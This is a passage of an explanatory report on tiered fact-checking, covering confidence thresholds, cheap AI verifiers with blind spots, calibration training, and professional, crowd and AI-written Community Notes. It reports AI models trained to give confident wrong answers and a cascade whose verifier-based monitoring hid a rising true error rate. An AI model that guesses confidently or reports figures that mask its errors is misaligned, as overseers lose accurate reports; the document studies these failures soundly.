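Even when escalating by confidence score clearly beats escalating at random, some mistakes are still accepted. In the running example, 40 of the cheap checker's 100 mistakes are among the 800 claims it accepts, a blind-spot rate of 0.4. With the four confidence levels used earlier, raising the threshold to 0.95 would escalate 24 of them. The other 16 have the highest confidence the checker ever gives, so the operator would have to deep-check all 1,000 claims to reach them.

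The operator can predict those 40 mistakes only if the scores are calibrated. If the checker is overconfident and 80 of the 800 accepted verdicts are wrong, the operator's records look the same, because the same 200 claims go to the deep check, which still changes about 62 verdicts.

### A cascade tested against a hidden answer key

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured a cascade's blind spot on maths problems. A small language model solved each problem, and a second model, the verifier, read the problem and solution and either accepted or rejected the solution. Elsewhere, a confidence threshold does this job. A teacher model replaced each rejected solution with its own. The experimenters used an answer key only to count errors, so the cascade worked as it would in ordinary use, where no key exists.

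The first experiment used the same verifier throughout (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and varied the size of the small model, using 300 school maths problems. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from the model with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to tell apart, so the share of wrong answers accepted seems to rise with model size and then level off.

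Larger models also make fewer mistakes, but probably not few enough to make up for this. Going by the reported margins of error, the smallest model got roughly 170 of the 300 problems wrong and the 14-billion-parameter model roughly 75. The verifier would then have accepted about 20 wrong answers from the first and about 40 from the second.

Rajput and colleagues next kept a 7-billion-parameter model fixed and changed the verifier, using 200 harder problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of the problems, even though the small model got only 39% wrong. They conclude that removing the blind spot cancels the savings a cascade is meant to provide.

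By their figures, though, GPT-4.1 caught about 74 of the 78 wrong answers and rejected about 18 right ones. Roughly a fifth of its escalations were unnecessary, compared with 70% in the running example, so it doesn't look wasteful. The bill was high mainly because the small model was wrong so often. A strong verifier also adds to the bill because it has to read every solution before the cascade escalates anything.

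The most worrying result comes from a cascade that retrained its small model on the teacher's corrections after each round. The verifier's estimate of the error rate among delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout, but the true rate, measured against the answer key, ranged from 14% to 32%. Retraining had made the small model worse, and the decline didn't show up in the monitoring because every monitored figure came from the verifier that had accepted the mistakes. The gap did not depend on the retraining, since even the lowest true rate was more than four times the monitored one.

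Rajput and colleagues did the retraining with a single random seed, so another run might not reach 32%. This caveat doesn't apply to the comparisons of model sizes and verifiers, which involved no training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current verifier would probably catch more mistakes in school maths. Maths problems have one right answer that follows from the question, while a factual claim depends on outside evidence, so the blind spot for factual claims could be larger or smaller.

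Even when retraining works, its benefit is limited because the mistakes that the first checker accepts never become training examples. In the running example, the checker could learn from the 60 mistakes that reach the deep check, but not directly from the other 40. If every four corrections also fixed one accepted mistake, 25 of the 40 would remain.

Rajput and colleagues tried two remedies in a simulation where retraining did improve the small model. With one verifier, the true error rate settled at 25% while the monitored rate was 4.6%. Using four verifiers and rejecting an answer if any of them objected cut the true rate to 14%, but required four times as much verification. Randomly auditing 40% of the answers against the truth, and training on what the audits found, cut it only to 22%. The simulation gave each verifier its own independent blind spot, which favors using several verifiers,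 since real models often share weaknesses. Unlike the extra verifiers, the audits would also have let the operator see that the 4.6% was wrong.

### Mistakes that look like right answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions, and compared error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This is evidence against the explanation that verifiers miss more of a stronger model's errors because that model fails only on harder problems, where a verifier is likely to fail too.

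The weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. The stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on college-level knowledge questions and logical reasoning, so the blind spot is less likely to be specific to maths. An operator who upgrades the cheap tier should measure the blind-spot rate again, because the old figure may be far too low.

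Repeated sampling also misses any mistake that the cheap model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the mistakes that a model repeated in all 15 samples from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying mistakes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and dataset, but its AUROC for the repeated ones was 0.36 to 0.54, which is around chance or worse.

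Token probabilities, which don't depend on disagreement between samples, were also poor at detecting the repeated mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63. Larger models made fewer mistakes that varied between samples but about as many repeated ones.

Models from different families tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B also repeated a wrong answer on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the internal states of two models instead of one. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, its AUROC for repeated mistakes was 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for a detector that used only the first model. The method needs labelled examples. It also needs access to the models' internal states, so it doesn't work with most commercial models.

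### Training that rewards confident guesses

Many current language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards each right answer. In the usual version, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A wrong guess then costs no more than an honest "I don't know", so the model does best by always answering. (Benchmarks that count only right answers create a similar incentive.)

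*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence on reinforcement learning because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly raised abstention, and the reinforcement learning stage lowered it.

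The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that models internally registered a problem as unsolvable but did not abstain. An operator could therefore check the reasoning for doubt as well as the verdict. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, it also flagged more questions that the model could answer. Telling the models when to abstain worked better, raising abstention without many false alarms.

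The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found that reasoning models made up answers more often, although giving one model more room to reason didn't make it worse. In the computer-terminal tasks of *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning models made far fewer errors than the others (5.9% to 21.0%, compared with 26.3% to 56.5%), but they were allowed 64 times as much text. Questions whose right answer was "cannot determine" remained the hardest, and the best models, including GPT-5.5, got 76.9% of them right. A checker with that accuracy would give a true-or-false verdict on about a quarter of the claims it should mark "unsettled".

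Rewarding calibration during training is the remedy with the clearest numbers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the documents needed to answer them. They used the same reward Guo and colleagues later used for their retrieval trigger, which gives a model the most reward for stating its true chance of being right. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

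| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

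With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been almost 100% on nearly every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means that escalating by stated confidence would have been no better than escalating at random. The reward for calibration fixed most of this and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Reinforcement does not account for all the overconfidence in the table. The model was overconfident before the training, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell afterward because its accuracy rose while its confidence stayed the same. The error rose only on the other datasets. The badly calibrated model's token probabilities still ranked its HotpotQA answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. An operator with access to those probabilities could have escalated a fixed share of the answers without retraining the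 model.

Researchers have since proposed several refinements. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration, and found that separating the two improved calibration while accuracy stayed level. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also prevented the decline without losing accuracy, in two small maths models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) teaches the model to use a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement begins, and reports better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adjusts a confidence value read directly from the model, which is easier to train than a percentage the model writes out. Much of this work uses maths and programming problems,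 which a program can mark automatically, but fact-checkers would have to label claims.

### How the newest models do when wrong answers cost points

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis, gives a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5 answered 81% of the questions it didn't get right with a wrong answer, or about 49% of all questions, so its score was below zero. Only three leading models scored above zero.

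A year later the scores are much higher, although Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out at about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% unanswered.

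Fable 5.1 answers about 90% of the questions (its coverage) and gets about 24% of those answers wrong (its selective risk). Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 63% and gets about 7% of those wrong. With a reliable second tier, Gemini would be the safer first checker for claims like these, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. The comparison could change if Fable's wrong answers came with low confidence scores, since a threshold would then catch them, but the test doesn't record confidence scores.

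### When the incoming claims change

A threshold that works when an operator sets it can fail a month later if new kinds of claims arrive, because the checker's confidence may not mean the same thing for them. The last two columns of the table above show this for questions from six datasets not used in training. The separate confidence model, trained to predict mistakes on HotpotQA, had a calibration error of 0.07 on that dataset and 0.24 on the other six. For the model rewarded for calibration, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

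Its AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. So when claims change, escalating the least certain 20% may work better than escalating everything below 0.93 confidence. This works less well when old and new claims arrive together. If a checker is overconfident only about a new epidemic, its mistakes about the epidemic will have higher confidence scores than its correct verdicts on familiar subjects, and escalating a fixed share will miss them.

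Recent events are a particular risk because a model can give an outdated answer with high confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the more accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. An operator who picks a first-tier checker by its general accuracy could therefore get one that is more likely to give an outdated answer instead of abstaining.

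The standard remedy is recalibration, which replaces the checker's stated confidence with the accuracy that people have measured on similar claims. In the earlier audit example, 30% of the accepted verdicts on an epidemic were wrong, so the operator would treat confidence on that subject as 0.70, whatever the checker reports. The separate confidence model in the table, a more elaborate form of recalibration, removed about four-fifths of the calibration error on the questions it had learned from but only about half on the others, which suggests that a correction works less well on new subjects. A desk therefore needs fresh labels whenever the subject changes, and these must come from people or sources that don't rely on the checker. Applying the same correction to every claim also doesn't change their order, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

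### Thresholds tuned on their own test

Some thresholds are wrong from the start because the operator chose them and measured their performance on the same claims. When Rosario and Atef switched to separate claims for the two steps, their cascade lost about two-thirds of its apparent gain over the cheap checker alone.

Trying several prompts raises the chance of a lucky result, just as trying several thresholds does. Suppose a checker's true error rate among accepted claims is 8%, and the operator wants at most 5%. In a sample of 100 accepted claims, the checker will make five or fewer mistakes, and so appear to meet the target, about 18% of the time. If the operator tries ten equally bad prompts with independent results, at least one will appear to meet the target 86% of the time. Prompts tested on the same claims tend to fail together, so the real chance is between 18% and 86%.

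The remedy is to set aside some labelled claims, choose the prompt, score and threshold without them, and use them only once, for the final measurement. If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, the next measurement needs new labelled claims. The guaranteed thresholds described earlier account for the search over thresholds, but not for prompts and models that the operator tried on the same labels and discarded.

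### Groups of claims that a single threshold serves badly

An overall error rate that looks acceptable can hide a group of claims on which the checker is often wrong but seldom unsure. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets on which models are known to learn misleading shortcuts. In one set of X-rays, many patients with fluid around a lung already had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then miss patients who had not yet been treated, the ones a doctor most needs to find.

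In the dataset closest to claim checking, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "not" are a misleading shortcut. When the model had to judge every pair, it was right on 65% of the worst group and 77% of the next worst. When it judged only the half of the pairs it was most confident about, those figures rose to 75% and 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers in that group were the most likely to be wrong.

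The running example can hide the same problem. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are in a language the cheap checker handles poorly:

| | Main language | Second language | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes by the cheap check | 60 (7.5%) | 40 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Claims escalated | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Mistakes among those | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Mistakes among accepted claims | 10 of 630 (1.6%) | 30 of 170 (17.6%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

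The overall error rate halves, as before. But nearly all of the improvement is in the main language, and the accuracy gap between the two languages widens from 12.5 points to 16. The blind-spot rate is 17% in the main language and 75% in the second.

An operator who knows the language of each claim can set a separate threshold for each language. In this example, the accepted verdicts in the second language are right only 82.4% of the time, well below the 93% break-even point for a deep check. Sending all 170 of them for a deep check would cost 8,500 units and reduce total mistakes from 44 to about 17. If each mistake costs 1,000 units, the avoided mistakes would have cost about 26,600 units.

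The choice is harder if the operator can run only 200 deep checks. Using all of them on the second language would leave about four mistakes there and 60 in the main language, for a total of 64. The operator would have to decide whether a smaller gap between the groups justifies 20 more mistakes overall.

The evidence for separate thresholds is mostly arithmetic of this kind. Jones and colleagues instead tested training the model to do as well as possible on its worst group. This made accuracy more even across groups from the start, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group, at close to the rate they would expect if the model abstained without regard to group. The method needs group labels only during training, whereas separate thresholds need them for every incoming claim.

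Separate thresholds also assume that, within each group, more confident verdicts are more likely to be right. In a group like the one in the celebrity photographs, where the most confident verdicts are the least accurate, a stricter threshold would keep the verdicts most likely to be wrong and send up the others. The operator would do better to send up the whole group until the checker improves. A stratified audit could reveal such a group, but only if the desk already suspects which groups to examine separately.

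## Is the costlier check more reliable?

Escalating claims that the first checker often gets wrong helps only if the upper tier gets more of them right. In the running example, the deep check is right 98% of the time, but that figure is invented. If it were right on only 75% of the 200 escalated claims, it would make 50 mistakes, and the total number of mistakes would be 90 instead of 44. Escalation would then prevent only ten mistakes. If each mistake costs 1,000 units, preventing them saves 10,000 units, which is exactly what escalation costs. Below 75% accuracy, the operator would do better to keep every cheap verdict.

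The upper tier may be a professional fact-checker, a crowd of volunteers or a more thorough automated system. Researchers have studied all three, but rarely on the same claims.

### How often professionals agree

If two professionals reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one is wrong. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* looks for such conflicts between Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, from January 2016 to August 2022. Software matched articles about the same claim even when the wording differed. Of the 11,639 articles from Snopes, only 749 (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact. Fact-checking sites choose claims for many reasons, so the small overlap is not evidence that either site is inaccurate.

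Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings in 521 of the 749 cases, or 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 by hand. They attributed 98 to different rating scales, since Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" that PolitiFact lacks. Another 59 came from a difference in emphasis, 57 from claims that were similar but not the same, and 13 from timing. That left one real conflict, over a column in which Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported. Snopes took the word to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include any American.

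One conflict in 749 probably overstates the agreement, because the 57 mismatched pairs should not count and the sites were not working independently. In April 2021, Snopes gave an "Unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False" and cited the Snopes article. Both ratings may have been right on the evidence available at the time, but checkers who read each other's work can repeat each other's mistakes.

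The claims that a threshold escalates are also harder than average. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* describes an earlier study of statements by the 2016 US presidential candidates, in which two fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements. Agreement on escalated claims is therefore likely to be lower than 69.6%, at least before any differences are explained away.

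### What reviewers know about a deferred case

An upper tier's average accuracy can be a very poor guide to its accuracy on the cases it receives. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Software decided whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred the 1% it was least fit to judge. Across all the photographs used to set the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the software 97.2%.

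Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. When given no information about the software, the participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop from 96.1% comes from using newcomers instead of the project's volunteers, but the deferred photographs were also much harder. An operator who assumed 96% accuracy for the upper tier would have badly overestimated the benefit of escalating.

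What the participants knew about the software also affected their accuracy. The last two figures below are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the software | 58.4% |
| That the software had deferred | 61.9% |
| The software's verdict | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the software had failed on a photograph. Seeing the software's verdict did harm because it influenced people more when it was wrong. On photographs the software had misjudged, accuracy was 41.9% for participants who saw only its verdict and 50.6% in the other conditions. Seeing a correct verdict raised accuracy by just 5.1 points, because people tended to agree with the software on those photographs anyway.

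A fact-checking desk could apply this by hiding the first checker's verdict from reviewers and telling them only that the checker was unsure. In the running example, 60 of the 200 escalated claims arrive with a wrong verdict. If seeing that verdict lowered reviewers' accuracy on those claims by 8.7 percentage points, as it did with the misjudged photographs, about five more mistakes would remain after the deep check.

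The advice may not apply to every kind of reviewer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding doubtful AI predictions from clinicians partly protected them from the AI's errors. But clinicians who knew the AI had abstained made significantly more false negatives. The nearest equivalent in fact-checking is a false pass, so a desk should test the message on its own reviewers and count each kind of error separately. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold elsewhere either. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew of the deferral, but the other information affected them slightly differently.

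### Machines measured against professionals

A machine can also serve as the deep check. SAFE (2024) splits a long answer into separate facts and checks each one using a language model with a search engine. Researchers soon used it to grade other models. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but used Wikipedia instead of Google, and reports a correlation with SAFE of 0.93 for the number of supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Agreement with SAFE is limited evidence of reliability, however, because SAFE missed about a fifth of the false claims in one dataset in the comparison with FIRE described earlier.

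*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes a more realistic test of a newer system, RealTiCheck. The researchers hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. RealTiCheck searched the web for news about the same claims and used language models to judge whether each piece of evidence supported the claim. It labelled a claim "supported" if a large enough share of the evidence did.

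The evidence threshold is the share of relevant articles that have to support a claim. Suppose the search finds eight articles relevant to a claim that a factory fire has closed a motorway. At a 75% threshold, six of them have to support the claim, and at 25%, two are enough.

The 75% threshold is meant for work in which false positives are the main worry. At that threshold, the professionals agreed with 88% of the "supported" labels (a precision of 0.88). A strict threshold also leaves more sound claims unconfirmed, and in a tiered system people would have to check those.

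The 25% threshold is for a desk that wants to confirm most of the sound claims without accepting too many others. Arya and colleagues measure this with F1, which combines precision and recall, the share of sound claims that the system labels "supported". F1 was 0.83, which could mean a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.86. To their surprise, a simple majority vote often did worse than a threshold chosen for the purpose. With news this recent, many articles probably mention an event without confirming the detail in question, so only a few articles may support a sound claim.

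Precision also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose a system labels 90% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones "supported". If 60% of incoming claims are sound, its precision is 0.87. On a feed of rumours where only 20% are sound, precision falls to 0.53, although the system is just as good at telling sound claims from unsound ones. A desk should therefore measure the share of unsound claims that pass, which doesn't change with the mix in this way.

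F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous. Those claims may have been easier, but some of the system's apparent errors on other claims must reflect disagreement among the professionals. Because their verdicts were the answer key, the test can measure how closely RealTiCheck matches them but not which is more accurate. Both also had to rely on the first day's evidence, as Snopes did with DMX. A researcher could score the professionals and RealTiCheck against the same answers by rechecking the 174 claims a few months later, when more evidence was available.

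### A crowd that has to agree across a divide

Community Notes began on X (then Twitter) as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note needs agreement between raters who usually disagree, not just a majority of helpful ratings.

It does this by predicting every rating as a sum:

baseline + rater's leniency + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant) + note's helpfulness.

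Software fits these numbers to the ratings people have already given. Nobody specifies the viewpoints, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that on X they closely match the political left and right.

Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the baseline and leniency add up to 0.5, and raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1. If everyone at +1 rates a note helpful and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful, a slant of 0.5 predicts every rating, so the note's helpfulness score is zero, even if nine in ten raters are at +1 and the average rating is 0.9. If both sides rate the note helpful, slant can't explain the ratings, and the helpfulness score is 0.5. A note appears publicly once this score passes a threshold. The fitting also pulls the score toward zero when a note has few ratings, so in effect a note needs about ten to appear.

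A note on which raters don't agree keeps the status "Needs More Ratings" and is visible to contributors but not to ordinary users. Most notes end up this way. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or a final status, raters found 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The crowd, as the upper tier, therefore left about 80% of these notes undecided.

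The notes that appear seem accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The study covers one subject with plenty of authoritative sources, and it leaves out the accurate notes that never appeared. DiResta describes how influencers claimed that officials were rigging the Los Angeles mayoral count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this, and fact-checkers wrote it up. Both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none got through the rating process.

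### When AI writes the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people while only people rate them, and X adopted this in September 2025. By June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared publicly, according to Miller and colleagues. The number of notes appearing each day has risen by 86% since AI writers began contributing.

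Li and Bakker ran a test from outside the company. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer posted 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, and the advantage was smaller among raters closer to either extreme. However, 13.1% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only the raters who had scored every note on a post, the AI notes were again slightly ahead.

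All of these comparisons measure whether raters found a note helpful, not whether it was true. X's AI writer is built around the same measure. It predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, filters its drafts by their chance of being rated helpful, and deletes a published draft if the early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time, but an accurate note that divides its first raters is likely to get early ratings that look bad, so the writer may delete the kind of correction that the Los Angeles claims needed.

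DiResta built an AI note writer for claims about the 2026 US midterm elections. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to the raters. Fixed facts such as polling hours were relatively easy. Rumours about events that had just happened were harder, because somebody had to investigate them, and election officials often posted their explanations on social media pages that the bot couldn't read. In those cases the bot had to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information. Her notes therefore depend on professionals both to investigate rumours and to publish the answers where the bot can read them.

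### Meta's test in 16 countries

That dependence is central to a dispute over Meta's plans. The company has already replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, and on 9 September 2026 it announced a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Volunteers there can sign up to write and rate notes, but the notes stay hidden during the test and the professional fact-checking programme continues. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company will start publishing notes and move away from fact-checkers once it is confident that the system works well.

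Meta argues that it shouldn't be the arbiter of truth, and that notes draw on a broader range of voices than a few organisations can. Volunteers can also add context to opinions and posts by politicians, which Meta's fact-checkers may not rate. The company reports 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes in the United States, and says over 200 million people there saw a note in July 2026.

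The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, replied the next day. It approved of the careful testing but asked Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, because the two have different purposes and notes often rely on fact-checks. It also wanted Meta to review the American results first and to base each country's launch on the risks there. Meta had not yet sent the Board the criteria it would use.

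Some of those risks come from the formula itself. The Oversight Board's 2026 advisory opinion, *Community Notes*, points out that the software finds the single divide among raters that best explains their ratings. In the United States this is mostly party politics. Elsewhere it could be support for a particular football star, and the system would then reward agreement between rival fans while missing the ethnic or political division that leads to violence.

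Fact-checkers also object to notes replacing their work, though many have a financial interest in the outcome. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations in Latin America, wants notes to complement that work. It reports that 14 organisations in the region take part in Meta's programme.

The most direct evidence comes from *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, Indicator, 2026). Mantzarlis looked up the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% carried a Community Note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its system is still new, and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as the old American programme did with fact-checks.

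Both sides can be right, because volunteers may be adding many notes to posts that AFP would never have chosen. The 3.0% is also less striking when compared with the 6.4% overlap between Snopes and PolitiFact. But AFP had already debunked these posts, so volunteers had a source to cite. The posts without notes also included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. The higher rate on X suggests that Meta's rate could improve, though four in five of the posts on X still had no note.

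In the running example, suppose all 60 mistakes among the escalated claims are false claims that the first checker accepted. If the upper tier never errs but responds to only 20.5% of these claims, it corrects about 12 mistakes and leaves 88 in total. If it responds to only 3.0%, it corrects about two and leaves 98. The deep check, which sometimes errs but always responds, leaves 44.

*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that Meta labelled under its fact-checking programme in the European Union in 2025. The gap is wide mainly because Meta's software copies a fact-check label to matching posts. Meta can also add an existing note to near-identical posts if enough contributors agree, so Mündges exaggerates when he says that every copy has to go through the whole notes process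 again. The two totals also cover different markets and probably count different things. A figure for the old American programme would make a fairer comparison, but Mündges knows of none that has been published.

### Accuracy, coverage, speed and trust

Professionals are still the best choice for accuracy on difficult claims, although no study has scored them on such claims against an independent answer key. They can telephone a witness or ask for unpublished records, which volunteers and language models usually can't do. Published crowd notes may be just as accurate on subjects like vaccines, but the crowd publishes too few for an operator to rely on getting one for any particular claim.

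Machines are well ahead on coverage and speed. They can give a verdict on any claim within minutes, while professional checks take hours or days. Estimates of how long notes take vary widely. LatamChequea (2025) told the Oversight Board that a note on X took 14 days to appear on average, but a few very late notes can greatly raise an average, and AI writers have since become faster. In June 2026, a tenth of the posts in the largest feed available to X's AI writer reached it within nine minutes of posting. Notes still have to wait for ratings, and Miller and colleagues don't report how long that typically takes.

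A platform can combine the accuracy of professional fact-checkers with the coverage of automation by copying each verdict to matching posts, as Meta does in Europe. This works only for claims that someone has already checked, so a new rumour still has to wait for a fact-checker.

No tier has a clear lead in public trust. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, describes an experiment in which 291 Americans saw simulated posts with labels from either AI or human fact-checkers. Participants thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at piecing evidence together, but they trusted the two equally overall. The experiment did not include crowd notes. Miller and colleagues cite a separate study in which people trusted crowd notes more than generic warnings, probably because the notes explained what was wrong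 with the post. DiResta expects people who distrust institutions to give more weight to notes. That is plausible, but Arya and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers' warning labels worked even on readers who distrusted fact-checkers.

Nobody has put the same claims through all three tiers and compared the results. The Oversight Board did not do so in its opinion, because Meta hadn't asked it to compare notes with fact-checking and had given it only summary figures, in confidence. The experiment outlined earlier for a shallow and a deep check could include all three tiers, using a random sample of reported posts. Researchers would need to record how long each tier took and whether it reached a verdict.

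Meta's Latin American test is a good opportunity to do this because volunteers and professionals will be working on the same platforms while the notes are still hidden. The researchers would also have to record which notes cite a fact-check or appear only after one, since those notes may lose their source if Meta ends the professional programme. The notes that volunteers agreed on before any fact-check existed would best indicate how the crowd would do by itself.

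## Full queues and deliberate flooding

An accurate upper tier helps little if it can't keep up with the claims it receives. Suppose the 1,000 claims in the running example arrive every day, and the 0.93 threshold sends 200 of them to a team that can do 200 deep checks a day. If half the team falls ill, the backlog grows by 100 claims a day. After ten days, 1,000 claims are waiting and a new claim has to wait ten days for its check, by which time a viral claim will have done most of its harm.

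The desk should lower the threshold until the team recovers. With the four confidence levels used earlier, 100 of the 200 escalated claims have 80% confidence and include 20 mistakes, while the other 100 have 60% confidence and include 40. A threshold of 0.70 escalates only the second group, so the team reaches 40 mistakes a day, all on the day they arrive. With the old threshold, a team that takes claims in order of arrival reaches about 30 a day, and the wait keeps growing.

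The inequality (q − p)L > c gives the same answer if c includes the expected benefit of the check that a claim displaces. A deep check on a claim at 80% confidence costs 50 units and prevents an expected 180 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if it displaces nothing. If it displaces a check on a claim at 60%, the desk gives up preventing an expected 380 units of harm to prevent 180.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

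*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) turns this reasoning into a rule for social media platforms, where reviewers are especially scarce. It cites 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

In their model, software can detect only a post's type, such as whether it contains a sensitive word. It decides whether to leave the post up and whether to add it to the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the software picks a post from the queue. The reviewer finds out how harmful the post is and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong. The numbers of posts and reviewers vary over time, and people eventually stop viewing each post.

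The rule first estimates the loss from not reviewing a post. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good per hour. Whether the software keeps or removes them, it loses an average of 0.5 units per hour on each post. Posts of a second type do 10 units of good per hour 90% of the time and 40 units of harm 10% of the time. They do more good than harm on average, so the software keeps them, but it loses an average of 4 units per hour on each post because some are harmful. A rule based on average harm would review the first type, which is on the borderline, although reviewing the second would prevent eight times as much loss.

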